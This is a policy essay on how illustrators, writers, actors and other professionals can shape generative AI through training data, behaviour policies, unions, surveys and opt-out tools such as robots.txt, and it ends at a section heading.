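# Giving affected professionals a say in how generative models behave

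## Where professionals can intervene in a generative model

Generative models are AI systems that learn from large numbers of examples and produce new text, images, sound, video or computer code. Many of those examples were made by people who do such work for a living, such as illustrators, novelists, actors, programmers, doctors and lawyers. A model may imitate their work, replace part of it, or give advice that people would otherwise have got from them. These professionals have therefore tried to influence what goes into the models, what comes out of them and how employers use them. They have gone to court, held strikes, sold licences and sat on advisory panels.

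A developer is the organisation that trains a model and sets its default behaviour. A deployer, such as a film studio or a newspaper, uses the model in its own work. An affected professional is anyone whose work is used to train a model, or whose work the model imitates, replaces or gives advice on. That person is often not the rights holder, who owns the copyright or the right to a likeness. For example, an illustrator may have sold her drawings outright to a publisher, which then decides whether to license them.

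### The choices behind one picture

Suppose a user gives an image generator a photograph of a harbour and asks it to redraw the scene in the style of a named living illustrator. The resulting picture depends on choices that several organisations made over months or years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into stages, from data collection to updates after release. The table below roughly follows that order and adds the written rules that developers and deployers set.

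| Point of decision | Who decides | What can change after release | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Dataset curators and the developer | Only the data for the next model | Low before training; afterwards, usually a full retraining |
| Training | Developer | Nothing, short of a new model | Weeks or months, and hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system |
| Post-training | Developer, using raters it hires | The model's habits of response | Moderate computing, much labour |
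| Behaviour policy | Developer's staff | The text at once, the model only after more training | Low for the text, higher for the model |
| Output filter | Whoever runs the service | What reaches the user | Often days |
| Rules of use | Deployer | Who may use the model, and for what | A management decision or a new contract |

Someone first has to put an illustrator's drawings into the training data, the works and records from which a model learns. That person is probably not the illustrator and may not be the developer either. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), a study of who does what behind large models, distinguishes the people who create data from those who curate it, those who develop the model and those who build applications on it. Its example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developers used LAION, a dataset of captioned web images that another group had assembled. An illustrator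 who complained only to the developers would not have reached the curators. Excluding work is easy at this stage. A curator can drop files from a list, and a website owner can post an objection in robots.txt (a file that states which crawlers may visit) or enter one in a registry, though compliance is often voluntary.

During training the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. Her drawings are not stored there as separate entries. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can find one work among the parameters and delete it like a row in a database. The dependable method is to take the work out of the dataset and train a new model. Some methods that need less computing carry the same guarantee, but only if the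 developer built them into the original training. In practice, a demand for removal therefore usually applies to the next model.

Removing an illustrator's work from the training data may not stop a model from producing images like hers. Cooper and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained without in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still produce him when asked, because he appeared in people's personal photographs in the training data. Photographs of the illustrator's book covers, or drawings by her imitators, could have the same effect.

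This first training produces a base model. In the next stage, post-training, the developer teaches the model which responses to give. Contractors may write sample answers, or compare two outputs and mark the better one, and the developer turns those judgments into rewards for further training. At this stage, a model might learn to answer a request for work "in her style" with a close imitation, a loose homage or a refusal, but the raters do not choose which. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) found that raters are typically crowd-workers or contractors who rank outputs by criteria that the development team has set.

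A developer can repeat post-training after release without starting again from the raw data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have refined highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. A professional body could produce that many, but the researchers' examples came from stronger models rather than people, so a thousand answers by good lawyers might not have the same effect.

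The raters should in principle reward responses that follow the behaviour policy, the developer's written rules for how its model should respond. OpenAI calls its policy the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Outsiders can send feedback. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its model to "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" and made this a rule that neither deployers nor users can override. The rule's two worked examples concern song lyrics and a paywalled news article, and neither settles how the model should respond to a request to "draw this in her style". US copyright protects particular works and not the ideas in them, so a rule about intellectual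 property may not cover style at all.

OpenAI has kept revising the Model Spec, and in October 2026 it reorganised the guidance around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is care, which includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A profession with written norms can now cite that phrase. OpenAI still writes the text, sets the boundaries and trains the model. Deployers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within what the deployer allows.

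An output filter runs outside the model and blocks certain requests or results. A developer could add one within days that rejects any request containing the illustrator's name, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models "unlearn", treats suppressing outputs as the pragmatic alternative to removal, which is hard to guarantee and often means modifying every parameter.

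A filter on names does not stop a user who describes an artist's style without naming her. To catch the pictures themselves, the developer needs a filter that can recognise the artist's work, and will probably have to train it on that work. Cooper and colleagues argue similarly that a system that no longer contains Spider-Man cannot reliably block him. An artist who wants imitations stopped may therefore have to permit one more use of her drawings. Even then, if the developer has published the model's parameters for download, anyone can run a copy without the filter, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

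The deployer decides what happens to the picture. If the user works for a publisher, the publisher's rules may forbid AI illustrations on covers, require an art director's approval, or allow anything. Management can change these rules with a memo unless a contract with staff or freelancers fixes them. An illustrator can press for such a rule without knowing how the model works.

Suresh and colleagues argue that outsiders can have more influence here than at the earlier points. They reviewed schemes for public input into large general-purpose models and described a "participatory ceiling". Participants could vote on principles or rank outputs, but they had little say over whether a developer built the model, what other data it used or where anyone deployed it. This is because the companies in control have little incentive to share it, and because participants end up debating abstractions when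 a model is meant for every purpose. A teacher can say more about a tutoring tool in her own classroom than about whether a model should value respect above clarity. Suresh and colleagues would therefore move more decisions to the level of a field, such as journalism or clinical care, and to individual applications.

That seems right for the schemes they reviewed, which were rating tasks, rule-writing exercises, adversarial tests and workshops. It is less clear for a union that can strike or rights holders who can refuse a licence, since both have something to withhold. The case studies of field-level participation are hypothetical, so the proposal still needs a trial.

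### Degrees of influence

A professional can take part at any of these points and still have no power over the result. American city planning had the same problem in the 1960s, when federal programmes required residents to take part in decisions about their neighbourhoods. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to one of these programmes, Model Cities. Her *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked the arrangements she had seen on eight rungs, by how much power citizens had over the outcome. Four levels are enough for most disputes about AI: being informed, being consulted, bargaining and holding a veto.

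People who are only informed learn of a decision but have no way to change it. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black residents asked why a plan put four playgrounds in the white district and two in theirs. An official replied with a technical explanation of costs per square foot, and the residents endorsed the plan. A developer that publishes a notice about its training data but provides no way to reply is also only informing people.

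Consultation also asks people for their opinions, but doesn't assure them that those opinions will count. Arnstein was also wary of what such exercises measure. Many surveys had found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds, but the mothers had answered without knowing that free prepaid health insurance was possible. A developer that asks illustrators which requests its model should refuse, without raising the training data, can expect answers with the same flaw.

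In bargaining, which Arnstein calls partnership, the two sides negotiate and neither can change the ground rules alone. Residents in Philadelphia protested at the city's application for funds, rewrote its section on participation, and obtained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. They also got more than $20,000 a month, which paid for their own organisers and planners. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities reached any significant sharing of power, and in all but one of these the pressure came from angry residents, not the city. Arnstein thought partnership worked best where citizens had an organised base, money to pay their leaders, and technicians and lawyers they could hire and fire. An established union may have all of this, but freelance illustrators mostly do not.

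A veto lets people block a plan when negotiation fails. Arnstein describes it as one form of delegated power, but her examples are weak. The city council of Richmond, California, for instance, had agreed to a citizens' counter-veto, but its details were ambiguous and nobody had tested it. For a single professional, the nearest equivalent is an opt-in rule, under which nobody may use her work or voice unless she agrees.

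The shortened ladder leaves out the top rung, citizen control, and the bottom two, where officials only pretend to involve people. It also leaves out placation, where officials give a few hand-picked citizens seats on a board that can outvote them. A company's advisory council can work the same way. Arnstein cautioned that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc.

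The height of the rung also does not guarantee how good or bad the result will be. In Denver, planners intended to offer consumer education classes to residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged. The residents, who were only being consulted, explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their wage cheques. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

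### From a demand to an effect

Judging whether a process worked therefore takes a second measure, which follows the demand itself. It has five links:

1. Heard: someone with the power to grant the demand receives it and considers it.
2. Adopted: that person or organisation commits to it in a policy, a contract or a law.
3. Carried out: engineers, curators or managers change the data, the model, the filter or the way people work.
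4. Verified: someone who does not depend on the promiser's word checks the change.
5. Effective: the work or the worker is better off for it, in pay, commissions, credit, working conditions or the quality of what clients and patients receive.

The chain can break at any link, including between adoption and execution. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its production models did not fully reflect the Model Spec, because training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach contrary behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. The company made a similar admission about the October revision, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. A new sentence in a behaviour policy is therefore evidence of adoption, the second link, but only weak evidence of execution, the third.

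How easily outsiders can verify a change depends heavily on where it was made. Anyone with an account can test a filter by sending it requests, but almost no one outside the company can tell whether a developer left a set of drawings out of a dataset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers disclose limited and inconsistent information about their training data, partly to protect trade secrets. Outsiders cannot count an unverified promise as a success, even though the developer may have kept it.

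An invented case shows that a developer can hear, adopt and carry out a demand, and a tester can verify the result, without protecting the incomes of the professionals who made it. An association of 400 illustrators asks the developer of an image generator to stop imitations of its members. The developer's head of policy meets them in March. In May the company publishes a rule against requests that name a member, and in June its engineers add a filter. In September a tester hired by the association sends 1,000 requests containing members' names, and the filter blocks 970. The tester then sends 500 requests that describe a member's style without the name, and 400 of them return a close imitation. A year later, the members' income from book covers has fallen as much as that of illustrators outside the association. Publishers have kept generating covers by describing what they want, and the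 association has never asked the publishers for anything.

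## Deciding who speaks for a profession

In that example, the illustrators' association obtained a filter that covered only its members' names, so an illustrator who had never joined gained nothing from it. Whoever sets up a process has to settle early who will speak for the profession, because that choice largely determines whom an agreement binds and what the professionals can do if a company ignores them.

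### Six kinds of representative

| Representative | Whom its agreement binds | Whom it tends to leave out | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | The employers that sign, and the workers the contract covers | Many freelancers, workers abroad, data labellers | Labour |
| Trade association | Usually nobody, unless members sign one by one | Non-members, and members who disagree | Endorsement, publicity, money for lawsuits |
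| Collecting society (a body that licenses many creators' works together) | Members, for the rights they have handed over | Creators who sold their rights, and trades with no such society | A licence for many works at once |
| Rights-holding company | Itself, and in effect everyone whose work it owns | The people who made the work | A licence, and access to good copies |
| Experts hired by the developer | Only themselves | Everyone the developer did not pick | Their own hours, which the developer can buy elsewhere |
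| Volunteers from an open call | Nobody | People who missed the call or had no time to answer | Nothing but their answers |

A union can strike only against an employer, so film actors can strike against a studio but not against an AI developer that never employed them. Even where unions have leverage, few have made much progress on AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a study of European services unions in which 20% reported a collective agreement that addresses AI and 42% were in related talks. According to *Participatory AI* (2025), collective agreements rarely cover the design of AI systems, although Scandinavian unions bargained over workplace computers in the 1970s.

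Low membership also limits how well unions can represent a profession. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of people who make video games, in which about 57% thought it important for the industry to unionise, but only 23% belonged to a union or said that colleagues had discussed one. Some unions do accept freelancers, including four British unions that were partners in a study of 335 freelance creative workers, described in Queen Mary University of London's *Action needed to protect our creative future*.

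Associations can speak for more people, but with less authority. In January 2026, five British bodies representing over 80,000 creators and performers published a joint report on AI, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. That figure is their combined membership, and some members might not sign the recommendations.

A company that owns thousands of works can often withhold the most, but its interests may conflict with those of the people who made them. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, warns in *Generative AI* that some publishers may have licensed books for training without consulting the authors. Some authors now treat their publishers as a party to bargain with. Michigan Public (2025) reported on a petition asking publishing houses to pledge not to generate books that compete with their own authors' books. Interests can also differ within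 one institution. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) lists the groups involved at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: researchers who want scholarly texts for training, in-house publishers who hope to sell access, and the scholars who wrote the texts.

An open call lets anyone answer, but it favours whoever organises best. The UK government asked the public to choose among four options for copyright and AI, set out in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. They ranged from leaving the law alone to requiring a licence in all cases. The government preferred a middle option, letting developers use works unless the rights holder opted out. Rights holders campaigned hard against it. Of about 10,000 responses through the government's website, 88% chose requiring a licence in all cases and 3% chose the government's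 option, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). The result is good evidence that rights holders can mobilise, which matters to a minister, but it doesn't reliably show how opinion divides among creators, let alone the public.

Data labellers, who sort and annotate the examples that models learn from, seldom appear on any of these lists. Some don't know they are doing the job. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes "reluctant" contributors, including volunteers who maintain online communities and whose work ends up in training data. One of them objected, but the only way she could refuse was to stop volunteering.

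### What a ratification vote measures

A ballot is one of the few hard measures of whether members support their representatives. In April 2026 Hollywood's screenwriters ratified a new contract with the studios by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, according to Writers Guild of America West's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). Screen Daily put the membership at more than 11,000, so at most 39% of members voted yes. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, then ratified its contract with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Fewer than 18% of eligible members therefore voted yes.

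The actors' previous contract, in 2023, had only 78.33% approval but a turnout of 38.15%, according to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Update*. Support was higher then as a share of everyone who could vote, at about 30%. In the same year, 8,435 of the 8,525 writers who voted approved the contract that ended their 148-day strike. In 2020, when there was no strike, only 4,155 writers voted, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Members Ratify Contract With Overwhelming 99% Majority, Ending Strike*. The writers' 2026 turnout therefore looks normal for a year without a strike. Members who don't vote may be content, tired or indifferent, and we can't tell which from the figures.

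Each ballot also covered a whole contract, including terms on AI, pay, health insurance and, for the actors, pensions. A member worried about her health plan might have voted yes even if she disliked every AI clause. The vote gives the studios a valid agreement, but anyone who wants to know what actors think of synthetic performers (AI-made performers who don't copy any particular person) would have to ask them separately.

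### Expertise and stake

A representative may know what good work looks like, or have something to lose, or both. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans argued that technical decisions go wrong when people confuse expertise with political rights. One case they re-examined was that of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after Chernobyl fallout reached their pastures. The farmers had no scientific credentials but knew how their flocks grazed, and official scientists had neglected that knowledge. They deserved a hearing as experts, apart from their right to one as people whose living was at risk. Their theory also supports less public involvement in other cases.

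Developers of generative models can also easily confuse professionals' expertise with their stake in the outcome. Suppose a developer pays 50 well-paid law firm partners to grade draft contracts. They can tell it which clauses a court would reject. Unless it asks, they will not tell it whether junior lawyers should lose that work, and they may be the wrong people to ask. If the developer later announces that it "consulted the legal profession", it is presenting expert advice as consultation with the people affected. The reverse mistake is to ask people to settle a factual question because it affects them, such as having a nurses' union vote on the right dose of a drug.

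How much people have at stake also varies widely within one occupation. Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, interviewed 33 writers. One was a romance novelist who had asked her financial adviser how soon she could retire, because she expected AI to make it harder to earn a living. Another was a poet who had made $20 from poetry in a lifetime and felt ambivalent. Both know what good writing is, so a panel of poets could advise well on style, but it could still give poor advice about writers' income.

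### What professionals ask for

Gero and colleagues recruited writers through personal networks, cold emails, writers' forums and referrals from earlier interviewees. All the writers lived in North America. The researchers sought variety in genre, publishing route, income and use of AI, so the interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

The writers reasoned from three principles. First, many saw themselves as part of a "creative chain", in which everyone borrows from earlier work and owes something to those who come later. Some were therefore relaxed or even pleased about models being trained on their work. Second, they wanted respect for writing as skilled labour, which those who lived by their writing mostly took to mean payment. Third, they valued the human element in writing. They wrote from feeling and experience, for human readers, and had not chosen to write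 for a dataset.

A yes-or-no question about consent misses many of the writers' conditions and doubts. Several would happily contribute to a model that taught people to read. A fantasy novelist would consider agreeing if nobody could use the model to compete with them, but thought such a promise impossible to enforce. Others doubted that payment could mean much when each book is a tiny part of the data, and one journalist did not want a cheque for 23 cents. Most trusted only other writers to steer how models are made. They did not expect governments, publishers, universities or technology companies to look after their interests, although some relied on their agents.

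Surveys have measured support for the broad demands. In the largest, Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society polled 13,574 of its members in 2024. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, members were not necessarily opposed to training if they had given permission (91%), were paid fairly (96%) and were credited (87%). About 81% would welcome a collective licence, but the society would be an obvious seller of that licence, so this figure deserves some caution.

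The University of Cambridge, which had no such product to sell, anonymously surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 agents and publishing staff between February and May 2025 for *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* (2025). An opt-in rule was preferred by 86% of all respondents. If the law made opting out their responsibility, 93% of the novelists said they would probably or definitely do it, and 48% wanted a union or society to handle licensing. Nine in ten novelists had traditional publishers, so the results give little weight to self-published novelists, who may depend more on AI tools.

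Academics want similar terms. Most of the more than 850 academic book authors surveyed in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) did not oppose generative AI, but strongly favoured consent, attribution and payment as conditions. The Authors Guild, the main American writers' association, surveyed about 2,400 members in 2023. *AG AI Survey Reveals Authors Overwhelmingly Want Consent and Compensation* puts support for both consent and pay at 96%, but notes that members disagreed about licensing.

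Credit gets somewhat less support than consent and compensation. The Australian Society of Authors found that 98% of respondents wanted companies to ask permission and 92% wanted pay for past use, while almost 85% wanted credit. Some who declined credit did not want any association with AI. Kyi and colleagues, who interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers, concluded that consent, credit and compensation are less straightforward than the slogan makes them sound. They cite research in which creative workers gave up money in return for attribution, but one of Gero's novelists thought nobody would ever read a list of 864,000 contributors.

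The agreement on consent is too broad to be the result of surveying a single mailing list. The exact percentages are less certain to hold among people who belong to no professional society and ignore surveys. The figures also come mostly from writers, so they are a poor guide to what programmers, clinicians or lawyers want.

### Disagreement within a profession

In 2025 two organisations of writers took opposite sides in a lawsuit. Three authors had sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books, and a court allowed them to represent the rights holders of some 7 million titles. Authors Alliance (2025) filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request to appeal. It argued that many authors regard training as fair use (a use that American copyright law permits without a licence), and that three people who disagreed with them were now speaking for them. Two weeks later the Authors Guild (2025) and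 the associations of thriller, romance, and science fiction and fantasy writers urged the court to refuse the request. They argued that the court could identify and notify rights holders, and that a joint case was the practical way to deal with copying on that scale.

No one elected the three plaintiffs in the class action against Anthropic, but a class action can bind absent members who do nothing, which most associations cannot do. Anthropic later settled the case.

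Authors Alliance has over 3,000 members, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). They joined an organisation devoted to sharing work broadly, so their views do not represent writers in general. The same caution applies to the Guild. Some writers also want their work in the models for reasons that have little to do with fair use. Two of Gero's interviewees, whose racial identities are under-represented in literature and in model outputs, were enthusiastic about contributing. Another novelist was pleased to have influenced how "this machine thinks". Authors Alliance similarly argues against opting out because removing a diverse set of works from training data may increase the bias of what remains.

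Writers who use AI also view it differently from those who don't. In a survey reported by Self-Publishing Advice, 61% of writers used AI, and 92% of those said it made them more productive. Only 3% of the non-users considered it a positive force for the profession. A panel recruited from only one of these groups would give a developer a confident but misleading answer about what writers think.

Some of these conflicts need no spokesperson. If each author can allow or refuse training on her own books, those who favor it and those who object can both have what they want, although an author acting alone gains little bargaining power. But a rule about what a model may write for everybody requires a single decision for the whole profession. The choice of representative and a written record of who dissented matter most for such rules.

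### Are professions protecting their own market?

Illustrators gain if fewer people can produce a book cover, and lawyers gain if fewer people can draft a contract. The customers who would pay more or go without are rarely consulted. On this view, giving a profession a say in how a model behaves is like letting taxi drivers decide how many taxis a city may have. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* makes a legal version of this objection. It criticises the US Copyright Office for suggesting that AI-generated works such as romance novels could count as market harm merely because they belong to the same genre as the books used in training, even if they copy none of them. It argues that copyright should not shield authors from new and lawful competition.

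The Authors Guild, in comments to the US government in October 2025, replied that unlicensed training takes away authors' right to decide who uses their work, and that the resulting outputs compete unfairly with that work. The first argument is stronger, because it concerns work the author has already made and people outside the profession tend to agree with it. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI. They found that 90% of the public and 64% of the AI practitioners considered training without the copyright holder's consent unacceptable, even though many of the practitioners would benefit from freer access to data.

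Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most respondents were European, so the 90% figure does not represent any one country's population. The question also did not cover whether people would accept a more expensive or less capable model in exchange for consent. The survey does show that people other than writers object too.

Another reply appeals to users' own long-term interest. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) warns that AI may take over the tasks through which beginners become experts, eventually leaving fewer people able to do the work or check it. But it mostly proposes training subsidies and help for firms that keep developing junior staff. Because it favours investment over prohibition, it gives little support to a profession that wants a model to refuse its kind of work.

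The objection is therefore stronger against some demands than others. Tenants can see the benefit if their lawyers ask that a model warn users about court deadlines. But if the lawyers want the model to refuse to draft a letter to a landlord, they should have to show that such letters do harm, and tenants should be present when they make that case.

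## Keeping work out of training data

An illustrator can ask for her own drawings to be left out of a model without her colleagues' agreement. But the people who collect training data need to learn of her objection before they copy the drawings, because the dependable remedy afterwards is to train a new model. Nearly all the systems for registering objections are opt-outs, so anyone who stays silent counts as willing. These systems have kept some work out of some models, mostly where a company objected on behalf of thousands of people.

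### How the opt-outs work

| Method | Where the objection sits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A file on the website | Crawlers that ignore it or that it doesn't name; copies on other sites |
| Page tag | The code of a single page | Crawlers that don't look for the tag; copies on other sites |
| Blocking by the web host | The server or network, which refuses the request | Crawlers that pass for ordinary browsers; copies on other sites |
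| Registry of addresses | A list that developers check before training | The same picture at any other address |
| Registry of works | A list of digital fingerprints | Heavily altered copies, and pictures inside other pictures |
| Developer's own form | One company's records | Every other developer |

A crawler that obeys robots.txt downloads that file before anything else on a website and looks for rules under its own name. Two lines block OpenAI's training crawler from a whole site: `User-agent: GPTBot`, then `Disallow: /`. The owner has to name every crawler she objects to and know who collects data for whom. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, supplies many developers, so a site that blocks GPTBot but not Common Crawl's CCBot may still end up in a model. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries. Among the sites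 that blocked AI crawlers by name, between 18% and 53% also blocked CCBot, depending on the country.

Some companies use one crawler for both search and training. If a site's owner blocks Googlebot, the site disappears from Google's search results, so Google lets her list a second name, Google-Extended, in her robots.txt file. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that no crawler uses that name. Googlebot keeps fetching the pages, and Google promises not to train on them, but the owner can't tell from her server logs whether it keeps that promise.

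Newer signals let site owners specify how their work may be used, rather than which crawlers may collect it. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, introduced a robots.txt line that reads `Content-Signal: ai-train=no`. Owners can combine it with permission for search. The art site DeviantArt proposed two similar tags for individual pages, `noai` and `noimageai`, but they have no effect on crawlers that don't check for them. Few sites use them. Liu and colleagues found `noai` on 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024.

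All of these measures are requests to crawlers. A web host, or a network such as Cloudflare, can instead refuse to deliver the page. It compares each visitor's declared name, internet address and behaviour with those of known crawlers and sends an error message to any that match. This stops a crawler that ignores robots.txt, if the host or network can recognise it. Site owners often can't see which crawlers the service covers. To find out which ones Cloudflare's one-click option blocks, Liu and colleagues had to send requests under hundreds of names. The option blocked 17 AI crawlers but could not prevent training by Google or Meta.

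Registries are used at a later stage. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and developers download the pictures themselves. Before downloading, a developer can compare the list with a registry and drop the matches. A registry of addresses covers only the files at those addresses. A registry of works holds a digital fingerprint of each picture, so software can find exact copies anywhere and some altered ones. The software may still miss a tight crop or a photograph of a printed page.

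Some developers also take objections directly. OpenAI introduced a form with its image generator DALL-E 3 in 2023 that required artists to submit a copy of each picture they wanted excluded from training. An illustrator who objected to ten developers this way over 200 drawings could have to make 2,000 submissions.

### One illustrator, 700 files

Suppose an illustrator has published 200 drawings. All of them are on her personal Squarespace site, and 150 are also on ArtStation, a portfolio platform. Booksellers, reviewers and fans have posted another 350 copies on their own pages, which brings the total to 700 files, each at its own address.

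She starts by turning on Squarespace's setting against AI crawlers for her own site, which adds ten crawler names to her robots.txt. If those crawlers comply, their owners will not collect the 200 files there. She can't edit robots.txt on ArtStation, so the protection of her 150 files there depends on the platform. When Liu and colleagues examined ArtStation, its robots.txt did not block AI crawlers, but the platform did set puzzles for automated visitors and promised in its terms not to license users' work for generative AI training.

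Each website's owner decides for the other 350 copies. She could enter the copies' addresses in a registry, but she has to find them first. Say she finds 100 in a weekend and registers them along with the 150 ArtStation addresses. Now 450 of the 700 files carry some objection, leaving 250 without one. If those 250 include copies of 120 different drawings, a developer that respects every objection can still train on 120 of her 200 drawings.

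Social media makes this worse. *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use* (Hingle, 2026) points out that the signals on a creator's site don't follow her work when someone posts it elsewhere, and that platforms' terms are typically broad enough to permit training use by default. Information attached to the picture file is often lost too, since some platforms strip it out during upload.

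### How many people use them

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, whom they reached through professional networks and chat groups. Two thirds called themselves professionals and 87% earned money from their art. Most (59%) had never heard of robots.txt, and three quarters of those said they would probably use it after reading a short explanation. Even among the 38 artists who already knew about the file and had a personal website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine had no control over the file.

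The researchers then looked at 1,182 websites listed in the member directories of two American artists' associations. Of the eight most common hosting services, only Squarespace had a setting to disallow AI crawlers, and 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had turned it on. The paid version of Wix let artists edit robots.txt directly, but none had done so, and the researchers themselves found the interface confusing. A smaller service, Carbonmade, blocked GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers by default.

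Lawenda's figures show how much such defaults can affect national opt-out rates. In October 2026, 3.82% of the Czech websites on his list opted out of training in some form. The shop-building platform Shoptet accounted for 78% of them, because it had added a line against training to its customers' files a month or two earlier. Without Shoptet, the rate would have been 0.84%. Across the five countries, settings that were on by default were active on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on were active on at most 2.1%.

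About one in six of the American artists had switched on the AI setting, compared with only 0.19% of the Squarespace sites in Lawenda's data. The dates and countries differ, but a gap that size, about 90-fold, suggests that artists care much more about AI training than most website owners do, even though most of the artists had not used the setting.

Some owners leave their sites open on purpose. A shop may want AI assistants to recommend its products, and Lawenda cautions that inaction alone doesn't show that an owner lacks the skill to object. Large publishers also treat the block as something to trade. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, and many of them belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

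Estimates of how many sites opt out depend on the sample. Website lists drawn from Common Crawl undercount opt-outs because they leave out many sites that block Common Crawl. Lawenda drew a random sample from the complete register of Slovak domains and found that 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, against 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Samples of popular sites overestimate the overall rate. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) found that 16.8% of the 6,368 leading sites with a readable robots.txt blocked GPTBot in November 2026. AnswerIndex had first published 25.2% because it counted sites that blocked access to their robots.txt as blocking every crawler.

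### Whether crawlers obey

In Liu and colleagues' survey, 77% of the artists who were new to robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it. The researchers tested this by setting up two small websites, using robots.txt to close both to AI crawlers, and monitoring the server logs from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited. Seven obeyed the file, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, visited once without reading the file.

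Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a larger test on a busy university website. They replaced the site's robots.txt with a stricter version every two weeks and measured the share of each bot's requests that complied. The strictest version allowed bots to request only robots.txt itself. All requests from GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazonbot complied with it, compared with 3% from Bytespider and 1% from headless Chrome, a browser that runs without a screen and that many anonymous scrapers use.

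Applebot scored only 4%, although it had obeyed in the other test. The university's file may explain the low score, because it exempted Googlebot from the ban and, according to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot where a site doesn't mention Applebot.

Across all the bots, average compliance was lowest under this full ban, at 26%, compared with 31% under an earlier version that left one section of the site open. GPTBot complied less with the earlier version than with the full ban, and only about three in ten of its requests kept to the open section. ClaudeBot and Amazonbot complied fully with both. These results come from one site over two weeks, and some of the noncompliant requests may have come from other bots using GPTBot's name. Still, an illustrator who wants to close her gallery to GPTBot but keep her biography open should check her logs to see whether it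 complies.

Assistants that fetch a page because a user asked for it are a separate problem. Liu and colleagues got 23 third-party fetchers used by apps in ChatGPT's store to visit their closed sites, and only one read and obeyed robots.txt. ChatGPT's own fetcher obeyed it when they prompted it in November 2024. By August 2026 OpenAI warned in its documentation that robots.txt might not apply to that fetcher, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. PPC Land (2026) reported that roughly 15% of identified page-fetching agents reached pages closed to them on European sites in the first half of the year. The figure comes from TollBit, which sells websites a way to charge AI companies and so has an interest in publicising breaches. Such a fetch doesn't itself train a model, but the text may end up in training data if the company later trains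 on users' conversations.

Neither academic test covers developers that get their data from somebody else. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 is fairly reassuring about whether the large developers' declared training crawlers obey robots.txt. Robots.txt may fail against everything else, so website owners have good reason to block at the network as well.

Many artists alter their picture files to protect their work. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 83% had taken some step to protect their work, and 71% of those used Glaze, a program that makes small changes to a picture so that a model misidentifies its style. A related tool, Nightshade, is designed to disrupt what a model learns. Two of the researchers behind the survey helped create Glaze, and the survey spread through artists' own networks, so use among artists generally is probably lower. Unlike robots.txt, the protection from these cloaking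 tools stays with the file when a stranger copies it. But they do nothing for clean versions already online, and stronger settings leave more visible marks. Researchers have also found ways to weaken or remove the changes, and an artist can't update a cloaked picture after others have downloaded it. Cloaking may make imitation harder for a while, but it isn't a reliable permanent barrier.

### Two registries that developers used

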